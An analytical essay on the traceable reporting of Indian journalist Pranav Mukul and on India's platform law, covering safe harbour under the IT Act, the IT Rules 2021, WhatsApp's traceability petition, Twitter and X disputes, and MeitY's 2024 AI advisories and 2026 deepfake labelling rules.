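# Pranav Mukul's reporting on Indian AI and platform regulation

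## Pranav Mukul's career and the law he reported on

Pranav Mukul is an Indian journalist who has covered technology policy and, more recently, the business of technology. He worked for The Indian Express, a national English-language daily, and later moved to The Economic Times, a business newspaper. According to his public posts, he was at The Economic Times by March 2025 and perhaps by May 2024. It is unclear when he joined the Express or in which month he left.

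The gap matters particularly for the advisory on AI that India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued in March 2024. MeitY writes and administers most of the country's rules for online services. Mukul may have left the Express by then, so we can't assume the paper's coverage of the advisory was his.

### What can be traced to him

An ordinary news report shows what the reporter was following on a given day and whom he managed to reach. It is poor evidence of his opinions, because most of it is what ministers, companies and courts said, and editors cut and rewrite copy before it runs.

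Explainers involve more of the writer's judgement, because the writer decides which arguments a reader needs and in what order. Even so, setting out a company's case doesn't mean endorsing it. An explainer can also be hard to attribute. The Internet Society's *What are WhatsApp's arguments to fight the traceability clause* (2021) is a catalogue entry for an explainer of 26 May 2021 on a subject Mukul used to cover. The entry lists no author or newspaper, so the explainer can't count as his.

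Stories based on unnamed sources show that somebody inside a company or ministry was willing to talk. Readers have to trust the reporter about who that was, and often only later events show whether the source was right. Mukul's public posts come closest to his own voice, and they are good evidence of his employer and of dates. But they mostly promote articles, and sharing a story is weak evidence of a person's views.

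Two Economic Times stories can be tied to Mukul, one from September 2025 on the taxi apps Rapido and Uber and one from February 2026 on venture capital for Indian AI. His byline can't be confirmed on any article about the IT Rules 2021 (the government's main rules for online platforms), the March 2024 advisory, deepfakes or the proposed Digital India Act. He probably wrote about some of these, since he covered technology policy at the Express, but no particular article can be credited to him without a byline.

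### Two stories at The Economic Times

The Economic Times' *How Rapido rapidly raced to the top with bike taxis* is about Rapido, a Bengaluru startup that began with motorcycle taxis and overtook Uber in India. A reposted copy has no byline or date, so the attribution to Mukul rests on his own posts promoting the story in September 2025, which contain figures that match the text.

The most reliable figures come from outside both companies, from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower, whose data Citi Research published. Rapido passed Uber in monthly active users on Android phones in January 2024, and by July 2025 it had nearly 50 million to Uber's 30 million. These counts don't measure revenue, and motorcycle rides typically come in higher volumes. The Economic Times reported that Uber still held about half of the app-based market for four-wheeler cabs, while Rapido had nearly 30% and Ola, an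 Indian rival, had the rest. It gave no source for those shares or for its statement that Rapido had nearly half of the overall ride-hailing market.

Much of the rest relies on people who declined to be named. "People in the know" told the newspaper that Uber had cut fares by as much as 20–25% in Bengaluru, Gurugram and parts of Mumbai. An Uber employee said the company was completing only 50–55% of booked rides, against an internal target of 60%. An Uber executive conceded that Rapido's rise had forced the company to compete for drivers and passengers at the same time, after some years of focusing on service quality. An investor in the sector called Uber reactive.

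Uber's spokesperson disputed much of this, saying that fares had been "fairly consistent" for many quarters and that the figures put to the company on reliability, user numbers and commissions were "highly misleading or plain wrong". The article alone can't settle the dispute. It names a source for the user numbers, but the completion rate comes from one anonymous employee. Aravind Sanka, Rapido's cofounder and chief executive, said the company would put sustainable growth ahead of market leadership at any cost. Alongside his comment, the newspaper cited its earlier report that Rapido was burning $4–5 million a month in early 2025.

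The story does touch on regulation, through tax. Uber had begun to let drivers pay a flat Rs 120–140 a day instead of a commission on each ride, as Rapido already did. Some ride-hailing companies maintained that they did not have to collect goods and services tax on their drivers' behalf under such subscriptions. Uber was deducting 5%, and its spokesperson called the tax treatment unresolved. A policy reporter would notice this, but a business reporter might too. The piece comes closest to opinion near the end, in an unattributed judgement that Rapido "might have bitten off more than it could chew" by entering food delivery while still losing money on rides. It is unclear whether that sentence came from Mukul or an editor.

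In the February 2026 story, Mukul and a colleague reported that venture capital firms planned to commit $300–500 million each to Indian AI. The plans came amid a wider rush of announcements. *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit* (Nolan, 2026) described American investors and technology firms backing new computing capacity as executives gathered in New Delhi for one of the world's largest AI summits.

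At the same summit, 16 funds belonging to the Indian Venture and Alternate Capital Association promised Rs 500 crore (five billion rupees, or roughly $55 million) to AI startups, according to Outlook Business' *IVCA Members Commit ₹500 Cr for AI Startups*. The average is under $4 million a fund, about a hundredth of what Mukul and his colleague reported for each firm. But the pledge was a joint announcement at a pitching event, while the story concerned what individual firms meant to commit, so neither figure refutes the other. A plan to invest is also weaker evidence than an investment, and the story should be judged by whether the firms went on to invest sums of that size.

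Two articles are a small sample, but they suggest his beat had shifted towards competition and funding by 2025. They don't show how he covered platform law, which was the focus of his job at the Express.

### The law behind the beat

That law starts with the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act). Parliament passed it before social networks were a mass medium, and it does not specifically mention them. Chakravorti and Trachtman (2025) explain in *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India* that the Act covers platforms as "intermediaries", meaning entities that receive, store or transmit other people's content or provide a service for it. This wide category includes social media, messaging and video-sharing services, search engines, internet service providers and cloud companies (The India Forum, 2026).

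The point of the category is liability. A newspaper answers for what it prints. If a platform had to answer in the same way for each thing its users posted, it would face an enormous number of possible cases, because Indian law criminalises a great deal of speech: defamation, obscenity, content that promotes enmity between religious or caste groups, content meant to outrage religious feelings. Section 79 of the IT Act therefore protects intermediaries from liability for users' content, in civil and criminal cases alike. Lawyers call this protection safe harbour, and it comes with conditions. In Chakravorti and Trachtman's account an intermediary must:

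1. either do no more than provide access to a communication system, or else refrain from initiating a transmission, choosing who receives it, and selecting or altering what it contains;
2. comply with the government's rules for intermediaries;
3. remove unlawful material once it has "actual knowledge" of it or the government notifies it;
4. not aid, abet or induce the unlawful act.

The first condition was written for passive carriers and fits a modern feed badly, because a recommendation system arguably selects what a transmission contains. When Chakravorti and Trachtman wrote, no court had found, and the government had not suggested, that this violates the condition.

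Most disputes have been over the second and third conditions. The second lets MeitY attach new duties to safe harbour without going back to Parliament. Those duties are currently in the IT Rules 2021. PRS Legislative Research's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* explains that the rules place more duties on the largest social networks and also cover online news and streaming.

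The third condition depends on the term "actual knowledge", which the Act does not define. Under rules from 2011, a complaint from another internet user was enough to give a platform actual knowledge, so a platform that ignored complaints risked losing safe harbour. In 2015 the Supreme Court, in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, read the term to mean a court order. After that, a platform lost safe harbour only if it disobeyed a court or an authorised government agency, and companies no longer had to decide what was illegal. A private complaint is still enough in cases involving copyright or intimate images posted without consent.

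The government has since tightened the rules for its own takedown notices. Lexplosion's *India's new framework for online content regulation* describes an amendment under which a platform has actual knowledge only once it receives a court order or a reasoned written notice from an authorised officer, and then has 36 hours to act. The India Forum noted in April 2026 that the government had since significantly shortened takedown times.

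A platform that loses safe harbour loses a defence, though newspapers often write about the loss as a punishment. Somebody still has to bring a case about particular content and show that it was illegal, that the platform shares liability for it, and that section 79 does not protect the platform in that instance. Chakravorti and Trachtman find signs that the government may take a broader view, in which one failure to comply exposes a company to liability for everything it hosts. They think this view contradicts the text of the Act, and they seem to be right, given the wording of section 79.

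A case against Google shows how slowly the threat can work. In 2008 a complainant began criminal defamation proceedings against the company over content on Google Groups, its discussion-forum service. Google asked the courts to dismiss the complaint without a trial. Deciding that request took more than a decade, and the Supreme Court ruled that a trial should go ahead. As of early 2025, no Indian court had issued a final ruling holding a platform liable for unlawful content users posted.

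The government can act faster under section 69A of the same Act, which lets it order content blocked on grounds such as national security and public order. An intermediary that refuses risks a fine and up to seven years in prison. Chakravorti and Trachtman report that 13,660 blocking orders were sent to X, formerly Twitter, between 2018 and October 2023. The orders are confidential, which is probably one reason reporters on this beat rely so heavily on officials and company staff who won't be named.

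### Acts, rules and advisories

When an act of Parliament gives the government power to make rules, those rules are binding only within that power. The Government of India's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2022* (2022) open by citing section 87 of the IT Act as their authority, and took effect on publication in the Official Gazette.

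The distinction between acts and rules gives opponents two ways to challenge a rule. They can argue that it violates the constitution, a ground that also applies to acts. In *Shreya Singhal*, the Supreme Court also struck down section 66A of the IT Act, a ban on "grossly offensive" or "annoying" messages, on this ground. Opponents can also argue that a rule goes further than its parent act allows. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, examined the IT Rules 2021 on both grounds after MeitY notified them on 25 February that year. The second argument is strong when a rule affects safe harbour. A rule that made platforms liable as soon as a user uploaded something unlawful would leave section 79 without effect, and a ministry can't repeal a section of an act by writing a rule.

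MeitY may publish a non-binding draft of a rule for comment before the rule comes into force. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) describes one such draft, under which the government would treat ordinary users who comment on news much like registered publishers. MeitY invited comments on the draft until 29 April 2026.

An advisory is a notice in which a ministry tells companies how it expects them to act. Unlike a rule, it creates no binding duty of its own, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. But if the advisory concerns a duty that already exists in the Act or the rules, the ministry can later argue that the company neglected that duty and so forfeited safe harbour. A cautious legal department may therefore comply without waiting to find out whether a court would agree.

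## Reporting on the IT Rules 2021, checked against the rules and the courts

The best evidence that Mukul covered the IT Rules 2021 is a footnote by Freedom House, an American organisation that assesses political and internet freedom around the world. It cites an Indian Express report of 26 February 2021, "Govt frames new rules to hold social media, OTT accountable for content", and credits Aashish Aryan and Pranav Mukul. A citation is weaker evidence than a printed byline, but there is little reason to doubt this one, so the report can probably count as joint work. The footnote doesn't show which parts Mukul wrote or whom the two reporters relied on.

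Other Express reports from that year are credited to Aryan alone. Freedom House credits him with a 27 May report on the ministry's request for details of companies' grievance officers. Prakash (2024), a paper on internet blocking in India, lists him as the sole author of a September report on planned operating procedures for the rules. The 26 May explainer on WhatsApp's arguments still has no known author. No byline connects Mukul to coverage of the Twitter dispute of 2021, the later amendments or the litigation over the government's takedown portal. On those subjects, the legal texts can show only what an accurate report had to get right.

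### What the rules require

MeitY published the rules on 25 February 2021, and the larger platforms had until 25 May to comply. The Express headline on the morning after publication was right that the rules covered both social media and "OTT", the Indian term for streaming services. Its phrase "accountable for content" fits streaming services better than social networks, since streaming services choose what they show and the rules gave them a code of ethics. Social networks had to meet new conditions for safe harbour but did not become answerable for every user's post. The headline is still a fair summary, and editors usually write headlines.

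The heaviest duties fall on "significant social media intermediaries". The rules left the size threshold to a separate notification. According to WhatsApp's later court petition, that notification was issued on 26 February and set the threshold at five million registered users in India. A reporter writing on the 25th could have got the number only from an official.

All the best-known services were far above the threshold. The government's announcement, which the Embassy of India in Cairo reposted as *Government notifies Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules 2021*, listed 530 million users for WhatsApp, 448 million for YouTube, 410 million for Facebook, 210 million for Instagram and 17.5 million for Twitter. It attributed these figures to unnamed web portals whose numbers nobody had disputed. Three months later, WhatsApp told a court that it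 had "over 400 million" users in India. The difference doesn't affect WhatsApp's status under the rules, but a newspaper that printed 530 million as an official count would have given the figure more authority than the government did.

A company above the threshold must appoint three people who live in India. Firstpost listed a chief compliance officer, who is responsible for the company's compliance with the law, and a contact person whom the police can reach at any hour. The third is a grievance officer, who handles users' complaints. The compliance officer's post is the hardest to fill because the rules make that person liable in legal proceedings if the company neglects its duties. These companies must also try to detect certain kinds of content automatically, which PRS Legislative Research describes as a "best-effort" duty.

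Deadlines for handling complaints also apply to smaller intermediaries. Under the 2021 text, a grievance officer had to acknowledge a complaint within 24 hours and resolve it within 15 days. The platform had to remove material involving nudity, sexual acts or impersonation within 24 hours of a complaint from the person affected or someone acting for them.

The traceability duty drew the most opposition, and the government's summary of it was misleading. In a post reproduced by Firstpost, the government's press office quoted the minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, as saying that platforms would have to disclose the first originator of a "mischievous tweet or a message" if a court or government authority asked. But Rule 4(2) covers only large services that are "primarily" for messaging, so it is doubtful that it covers tweets. Mischief is also not a ground for an order, which must concern an offence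 that carries at least five years in prison and relates to matters such as national security, public order, rape or child sexual abuse material. A reporter who relied on the minister's words would have described a much broader power than the one in the Gazette.

### One message under a tracing order

Suppose a man in Nagpur writes a WhatsApp message that falsely accuses a neighbouring community of kidnapping children and urges people to attack it. He sends it to a friend, who forwards it to a group of 200 people. Within a day it has spread to dozens of other groups, and one recipient shows it to the police.

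The police can already read the message on the recipient's phone, but they want to know who wrote it. Under Rule 4(2), they need an order from a court or from the senior official who authorises interception under section 69 of the IT Act. Neither may issue the order if a less intrusive method would identify the author. WhatsApp would have to name the first originator, but would not have to hand over the contents of any message or information about other users.

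That is most of the government's case. In a press release quoted by GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, MeitY said that the requirement applied only to "Very Serious Offences" and that it passed the constitutional test of proportionality, which depends on whether a less harmful remedy would work. The rule also responds to a real problem. If the police can't find the man in Nagpur, they can only pursue the people who passed his message on, many of whom may have believed it.

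WhatsApp, however, has no record it could use to comply with the order. Its messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender's and recipients' devices can decrypt them. Each time somebody forwards a message, their phone encrypts it again, and WhatsApp can't tell from the encrypted copies that they contain the same text. It may know that one account sent something to another at a certain time, but not what the message said.

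The app would therefore have to create a tracing record when the man sent the message, before anyone suspected him. *SoK* (2022), a survey of methods for moderating encrypted messages, examined two proposals for doing this. Both require changing the app so that the provider holds tracing information for every message.

One proposal can use a hash, a short string that software computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, so the provider could compute the hash of the message the police supplied, look it up in a database and find the sender. In the other, the app would attach a "watermark" containing the account identity of whoever introduces new content. The watermark would stay with the content each time it was forwarded, and the provider could retrieve it under an order.

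Neither system reliably finds the author. If the friend changed one word before forwarding the message, the hash would change and he would appear to have originated a new one. If he retyped it, the watermark would disappear. If the man in Nagpur had copied the text from a website, either system would name him although somebody else wrote it. *Outside Looking In* (2022), another study of moderation in encrypted systems, calls the concept of an originator ambiguous and the hash-matching proposals impractical. When a message began abroad, the rule also treats the first person in India to send it as the originator, so if the author had been in Dubai, WhatsApp would have had to name the friend.

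WhatsApp maintained that traceability would "break" encryption. MediaNama (2021), an Indian technology-policy publication, put readers' questions to Anand Venkatanarayanan, an independent security researcher. Some readers asked why WhatsApp couldn't just add an identifying tag, since it already labels forwarded messages and collects data about its users. He answered that end-to-end encryption and traceability could not coexist. A forwarding label doesn't identify a message's author, so the fact that WhatsApp already uses such labels doesn't show that adding an identifying tag would be a small change.

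The answer depends partly on what encryption is supposed to protect. A well-designed watermark might leave WhatsApp unable to read messages in general. A database of hashes would let it check whether a particular person had sent a particular text, which would reveal something about what that person said. WhatsApp's narrower claim, that it would have to make every message in India traceable, is harder to dispute because nobody can predict which message an order will concern. Limiting the number of orders, as the government has said it would, wouldn't reduce the number of records WhatsApp would need to keep.

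Access Now's *Indian Government defence of Information Technology Rules places privacy and digital security at risk* (2021) makes a similar objection. The digital-rights group replied to MeitY's press release the same day and called the ministry's explanations "technically inaccurate".

### WhatsApp's petition

WhatsApp filed its challenge in the Delhi High Court on 25 May 2021, the compliance deadline. WhatsApp (2021) asked the court to declare Rule 4(2) unconstitutional and beyond the powers the IT Act gives the government, and to rule out criminal liability for disobeying it.

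WhatsApp's privacy argument follows the Supreme Court's 2017 decision in *Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, which recognised privacy as a fundamental right. Under that decision, an intrusion on privacy must have a basis in law, be necessary and use proportionate means. The necessity requirement includes some guarantee against arbitrary state action. WhatsApp argued that Parliament had never authorised tracing on encrypted services, that officials could order it without a judge's approval, and that building tracing for all users was far from the least restrictive method. It also argued that people such as journalists, political activists and lawyers' clients would speak less freely if they knew the state could trace private messages.

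The weak point in the government's position is probably that a tracing order doesn't need a judge's approval. Rule 4(2) allows tracing only when less intrusive means have failed, but an official can both decide that they have failed and issue the order. WhatsApp's proportionality claim is more debatable, because the company would have to persuade the court that investigators have other effective ways to find a message's author.

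WhatsApp's argument about the IT Act could succeed even if its privacy claim failed. Section 79 lets the government prescribe the "due diligence" that intermediaries must observe to keep safe harbour. WhatsApp contended that due diligence means care in running a service and cannot extend to rebuilding it. It also argued that the Act aims at uniformity with other countries' laws, and that it knew of no country that imposed such a duty on encrypted services. This second argument seems weaker, since a general aim in a preamble rarely prevents a country from being the first to impose a duty.

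The case has moved slowly. JURIST's *India high court issues notice to government in WhatsApp challenge* (2021) reported that the court asked the government to reply that August. WhatsApp later told the judges that it would leave India if told to break encryption, according to a headline in Scroll.in's *IT rules 2021* collection. The statement was conditional, so a report that WhatsApp was planning to leave would have overstated it. Amnesty International (2026) still listed the petition among challenges to the rules in April 2026. No final judgment on Rule 4(2) appears to have followed, so the duty remains in the rules and its validity is unsettled.

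### Did Twitter lose safe harbour?

Twitter missed the May deadline for appointing its three officers. The News Minute reported that on 16 June 2021 government sources circulated a statement to the media saying Twitter had "lost its status as an intermediary platform" and would be directly responsible for what its users posted.

In Rest of World's *The limits of Modi's power to control Twitter*, Apar Gupta, executive director of the Indian digital-rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, said that neither the IT Act nor the rules contained any process for granting or revoking intermediary status. Other legal experts told the publication that courts decide whether a company keeps safe harbour, and that the government's threat was essentially hollow.

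Rule 7 gave officials some support, because it provides that the protection in section 79 does not apply to an intermediary that fails to observe the rules. On that reading, Twitter's protection lapsed automatically when it missed the deadline, and the ministry did not need to revoke anything. But the statement of 16 June was then only the government's opinion of how a court should rule if somebody sued Twitter over a particular post, and it had no legal effect. Gupta was right about the procedure, though his point doesn't prove that Twitter would have won such a case.

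The ministry repeated its position in the Delhi High Court in July. Garg (2021), in *Due To Non-Compliance with IT Rules 2021 Twitter's Safe Harbour Immunity*, reported an affidavit saying that the immunity was no longer available because Twitter had not "fully" complied. The report's headline attributed the claim to the government but said the immunity had been "removed", which describes an automatic lapse as a government act. Other headlines that month stated the loss as a fact. The Next Web's *Indian government tells Twitter it's liable for illegal content* (2021) was more careful, saying the matter was "not a done deal yet". The record of the Rajya Sabha (2021), the upper house of Parliament, includes a question of 29 July that also wrongly assumed a government decision, asking what criteria the ministry had used to "rescind" Twitter's immunity.

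Reporters who wrote that Twitter "has lost" safe harbour were repeating the government's argument. An accurate report needed to attribute that claim to the government and explain that a court would make the final decision.

The threat may still have led Twitter to comply. Firstpost later reported that Twitter had appointed all three officers after months of haggling and a strong rebuke from the Delhi High Court. The effect of the officials' statements is hard to separate from that of the court's rebuke, or of a police visit to Twitter's offices in May over its labelling of posts by ruling-party politicians.

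By 2026 the government's claim had become more precise. ThePrint reported that the government told the Delhi High Court that X, formerly Twitter, was "liable to lose" protection for failing to act on posts by the journalist Rana Ayyub despite having actual knowledge that they were allegedly unlawful. This claim fits section 79 much better than the 2021 statement did because it concerns specific posts that X allegedly failed to remove.

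### Grievance appeals and government fact-checking

The next amendment let users appeal when a platform rejected their complaint. Singh (2022) reports in *India considering appeals panel with power to reverse Facebook, Twitter and YouTube* that MeitY published a draft in June 2022, quietly withdrew it and republished it within about a week. The ministry gave the public 30 days to comment and said the change would not affect early-stage or growth-stage Indian companies.

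The final version followed in October. Deccan Herald reported that the government would set up one or more Grievance Appellate Committees within three months, each with a chairperson and two full-time members. A user whose post Facebook had removed, or whose complaint about somebody else's post it had rejected, could now appeal to a committee, and the platform had to comply with the committee's decision. Appealing is cheaper than going to court, but it also gives government appointees the final say, short of a court, over what a private company hosts, including posts about the government.

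In January 2023 MeitY proposed a more direct rule, which it adopted in amended form that April. The adopted version let a fact-checking unit chosen by the central government identify online content about the government's own business as "fake or false or misleading". Platforms then had to make reasonable efforts not to host that content. The unit would not itself delete anything, but a platform that left a flagged post up risked losing its safe harbour, and few companies would take that risk for a user's post.

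Kunal Kamra, a political comedian, and organisations of editors and journalists challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court. The two judges split in January 2024, with Justice G. S. Patel in favour of striking the provision down and Justice Neela Gokhale in favour of upholding it. The government notified its fact-checking unit in March, but the Supreme Court suspended that notification a day later while the Bombay case continued. A third judge, A. S. Chandurkar, sided with Patel in September, and the High Court struck the provision down on the 26th. Patel and Chandurkar objected to the vagueness of terms such as "misleading" and to the government's power to judge statements about itself. They also found that the rule went beyond the IT Act, the same kind of argument WhatsApp makes against traceability.

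The ruling left the rest of the IT Rules in force, so a report that the court had struck down "the IT Rules" would have been wrong. A March 2024 report that the Supreme Court had found the fact-checking provision unconstitutional would also have been wrong.

### X's challenge to Sahyog

Sahyog is a Ministry of Home Affairs portal through which government agencies and police forces send takedown notices to platforms. The notices rely on section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act, the condition that an intermediary must remove unlawful material once the government notifies it. X sued in the Karnataka High Court in March 2025, arguing that this clause only describes when a platform loses safe harbour and does not empower anyone to order content removed. X said that power lies in section 69A, whose procedure requires written reasons and review by a committee, and that Sahyog lets officials block content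 without these safeguards.

A single judge, M. Nagaprasanna, dismissed the petition in September 2025. He held that X, as a foreign company, could not claim the free-speech right that the constitution gives to citizens, and that *Shreya Singhal* concerned the 2011 rules and did not govern those of 2021. The second point is debatable, because the Supreme Court in *Shreya Singhal* interpreted section 79 of the Act as well as the old rules, and MeitY cannot change the meaning of the Act by replacing the rules made under it. The later requirement that notices come from an authorised officer and give reasons meets part of X's complaint, but the government still decides for itself whether a post is unlawful.

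X appealed to a two-judge bench of the same court in November 2025. It is unclear whether that bench has ruled.

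## The AI advisory, deepfake rules and the proposed Digital India Act

No known article by Mukul covers the Digital India Act, the government's AI advisories or its 2026 rules on AI-made content, so this account relies on official documents and other people's reporting.

### A replacement for the IT Act

MeitY announced in 2022 that it meant to replace the IT Act. It presented its ideas at a public consultation in Bengaluru on 9 March 2023, in slides titled *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023). The ministry argued mainly that the IT Act was outdated. About 5.5 million Indians were online when Parliament passed it, compared with 850 million by 2023, and it treated all intermediaries as one type. MeitY wanted separate rules for each class, including online shops, search engines, games, streaming services and AI.

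The slides contain a single question on safe harbour: "Should there be 'Safe Harbour' at all for intermediaries?" The question was a serious one for the companies, though it didn't amount to a plan to abolish the protection. Without safe harbour, they would have had good reason to delete anything risky. Elsewhere in the slides, MeitY said that platforms' discretion to moderate "fake news" should itself be regulated, in light of users' right to free speech. That conflicts with removing safe harbour, and the slides don't reconcile the two ideas.

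MeitY also proposed to define and regulate "hi-risk AI systems" through legal rules and quality testing, and listed a right against automated decision-making among users' rights. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, later judged that the presentation treated AI harms mainly as misinformation. That seems a little unfair, since the slides also mention advertising, security flaws and automated decisions. But they don't specify which systems would count as high-risk or who would test them.

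The case for the law came mostly from the government. At a consultation in Mumbai, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for information technology, presented it as a way to protect citizens' rights while leaving room for innovation, according to Digital India (2024), the website of the government's digital programme. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation objected to its breadth, saying in NDTV's *Need More Deliberations On Digital India Act Objectives* (2023) that it was "trying to do a lot of things at the same time". His objection was reasonable, since the slides range from the market power of app stores to digital inheritance and identity checks on buyers of spy-camera glasses.

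A draft of the Digital India Act once seemed close. Economic Laws Practice (2023), a law firm, promoted a May 2023 Indian Express article that included the views of one of its partners, under the headline "Digital India Bill draft soon", but did not name the reporter. An undated headline on the Digital India site quotes Chandrasekhar as saying that the draft was ready and would be out soon. In March 2024, however, the Internet Governance Project noted that the government had still not disclosed it. The government does not appear to have published a bill since, and the IT Act remains in force. MeitY has instead pursued parts of the plan through advisories and amendments to the rules under that Act.

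### The deepfake advisory

Deepfakes are realistic audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned the country about them on 17 November 2023. MeitY then held two meetings with the industry, according to FinTech BizNews' *Comply With IT Rules, Intermediaries Advised*. On 26 December, the ministry sent an advisory to all intermediaries.

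The December advisory mostly reminded companies of an existing duty, so the ministry's legal position was fairly safe. MeitY said in a parliamentary answer that it had told companies to align their terms of use fully with Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules 2021 (Rajya Sabha, 2024). That rule lists 11 kinds of content that users may not post, and Chandrasekhar stressed that misinformation was among them.

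The ministry described the problem more loosely. In its parliamentary answer, it referred to "misinformation including deepfakes" and then said that misinformation is "nothing but deepfakes powered by AI". Most misinformation doesn't need AI, and an obvious parody made with AI may not mislead anyone. A reporter who repeated the ministry's wording would have confused how content is made with a reason for removing it.

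### Gemini and the permission requirement

Early in 2024, a journalist asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Modi's policies were "fascist". Its answer angered the government. Chandrasekhar called Gemini's handling of the question "malicious" and said it broke the rules for intermediaries and provisions of criminal law.

The legal claim was weaker than he made it sound. Safe harbour protects a company that carries other people's content, but Google's own model had generated this answer. The Internet Governance Project pointed out that the IT Rules 2021 don't explicitly define AI models as intermediaries. If Gemini falls outside the definition, Google can't have breached an intermediary's duties by publishing the answer, but it also can't claim safe harbour if somebody sues over it.

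MeitY issued its AI advisory on 1 March, a few weeks before a general election. MeitY opens the transcribed text, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), by presenting it as a continuation of the December notice and complaining that platforms were neglecting their duties under the 2021 rules. Although the text does not open with Gemini, the Internet Governance Project linked the advisory to the Gemini dispute. One clause closely fits that dispute, requiring companies to ensure that their systems did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections.

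The clause that caused the uproar required companies to get "explicit permission" from the government before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. The advisory did not define either term. Every language model makes mistakes, so a strict official could have called any of them unreliable.

Technologists warned of a "licence raj", a reference to the permits that Indian businesses once needed for much of what they did. Chandrasekhar replied that the requirement was aimed at significant platforms and that startups would not need permission, but the advisory's text made no such distinction. The minister's statement may have indicated how officials intended to act, but it didn't amend the advisory, so a startup would have taken a risk by relying on it. The exemption was also awkward because Krutrim, an Indian chatbot launched a month earlier, had given users many inaccurate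 and invented answers without causing a comparable row, as the Internet Governance Project noted.

The stronger objection was that MeitY had no power to create a licence in this way. A licensing requirement makes an otherwise lawful act unlawful until the state consents to it. That needs a basis in law, and section 79 only sets the conditions for safe harbour. Chandrasekhar argued that the advisory would help shield AI companies from liability. That is a reasonable defence of the warnings to users, since a company that has told people its chatbot makes mistakes is in a better position if they complain, but it doesn't explain why the company should also need permission.

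### The text of 15 March

MeitY replaced the advisory two weeks later, on a Friday evening. The law firm JSA compared the two versions in *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024). *India's foray into regulating AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gives more detail on the first version.

| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under-tested or unreliable models | Explicit government permission before release | No permission, but a warning to users that output may be unreliable |
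| Form of the warning | A "consent popup" | A consent pop-up or an equivalent |
| Labels and metadata | Must identify the intermediary or first originator of possible misinformation or deepfakes | Must also identify a user or computer that later changed the content |
| Companies covered | No distinction by size in the text; "significant" platforms, according to the minister | All intermediaries and platforms |
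| Unlawful content | Content unlawful under the IT Act and its rules | Also content unlawful under any other law |
| Report to the ministry | Within 15 days | None |

News coverage led with the end of the permission requirement, and Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) also set out the labelling duties that remained. But the second advisory was stricter than the first in several ways. It covered more kinds of unlawful content and applied to all platforms, without the exemption the minister had promised startups. Like other platforms, startups no longer needed permission, but MeitY now expected them to label content and warn users.

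The metadata clause resembles the traceability duty that WhatsApp is fighting in court, but does not require an order about a serious offence. The advisory asked companies to prepare, before any suspicion arose, to identify people who had merely altered content.

JSA doubted that even the revised advisory was enforceable, because its legal basis was unclear. It also noted that MeitY had still not said what "unreliable" meant or what kind of label would be sufficient, and that a pop-up meant to obtain consent is an odd way to deliver a warning. An article on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, later said that MeitY's advisories on generative AI lacked statutory force and that nobody had enforced them thoroughly.

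In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Nachiappan (2024) read the withdrawal as evidence that the government was agile. The government did correct its mistake quickly, but the industry's main objections were predictable. If the government had published a draft, it would probably have heard them before companies had to wonder whether their products were legal.

### Binding rules for AI-made content

MeitY next used its power to make rules. In October 2025 it published a draft that would require labels on AI-made content, described in Outlook Business' *Govt Tightens Grip on Deepfakes, Drafts Rules for AI Transparency*. It notified the final amendment on 10 February 2026, and Khaitan & Co's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) gives 20 February as the date it took effect. Companies therefore had ten days to prepare for the final text. (Mukul's one traceable story from that month was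 about venture capital.)

The amendment regulates "synthetically generated information". According to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026), this means realistic audio, images or video created or altered with AI. An AI-made clip of a minister announcing a fake curfew, for example, would need a label. The definition excludes accessibility improvements, good-faith educational or design work, and routine editing such as correcting the colours in a real clip.

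Text also seems to fall outside the definition. The advisory of 15 March 2024 covered it, according to the wording quoted by Udayavani, a regional news outlet. So the written answer about Modi that preceded the 2024 advisories would probably not need a label under the 2026 rules.

MeitY made one concession on labels. The draft required them to cover 10% of the visual area, but the final rules require only that they be "prominent", as Singh (2026) reported in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*. Platforms must also attach permanent metadata or identifiers where possible. In April MeitY proposed tightening the labelling duty again by requiring labels to stay visible for the whole length of a video, according to Mondaq's *The rising tide of deepfakes in India* (2026). The government's decision on that proposal is unclear.

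The new deadlines matter more to users who never use AI. A platform now has three hours, instead of 36, to remove content after a court order or a valid government notice. It has two hours to act on complaints about nudity, impersonation or intimate images posted without consent, and seven days, instead of 15, for ordinary complaints.

News reports were inconsistent about these changes. Singh's August 2026 article in The Pioneer presented the three-hour limit as a proposal, but Human Rights Watch had already dated it to the February amendment, and so had The Pioneer a month before Singh's article. The Pioneer also described the limit as a rule about AI content, while Human Rights Watch described it as covering unlawful content in general. The broader description is probably right, because the previous 36-hour limit was not specific to AI.

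Officials argued that 36 hours was too long once something had gone viral, which is hard to deny for a convincing fake released the day before an election. But a shorter deadline gives a moderator very little time to tell a deepfake from satire, or to question a notice that looks wrong. Platforms may rely on automated removal, and a company that deletes a lawful joke faces a much smaller legal risk than one that leaves up an unlawful fake. Soumyarendra Barik of The Indian Express reported on 24 March 2026 that the government might cut the blocking deadline further, to one hour, according to a footnote in Amnesty International's submission.

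### The draft of 30 March 2026

Nearly seven weeks after notifying the deepfake amendment, MeitY proposed a fix for the problem that had weakened its advisories. Its *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026) contains a new Rule 3(4) that would require intermediaries to comply with any clarification, advisory, direction, code of practice or guideline the ministry issued in writing about their duties. Compliance would become part of the "due diligence" on which safe harbour depends.

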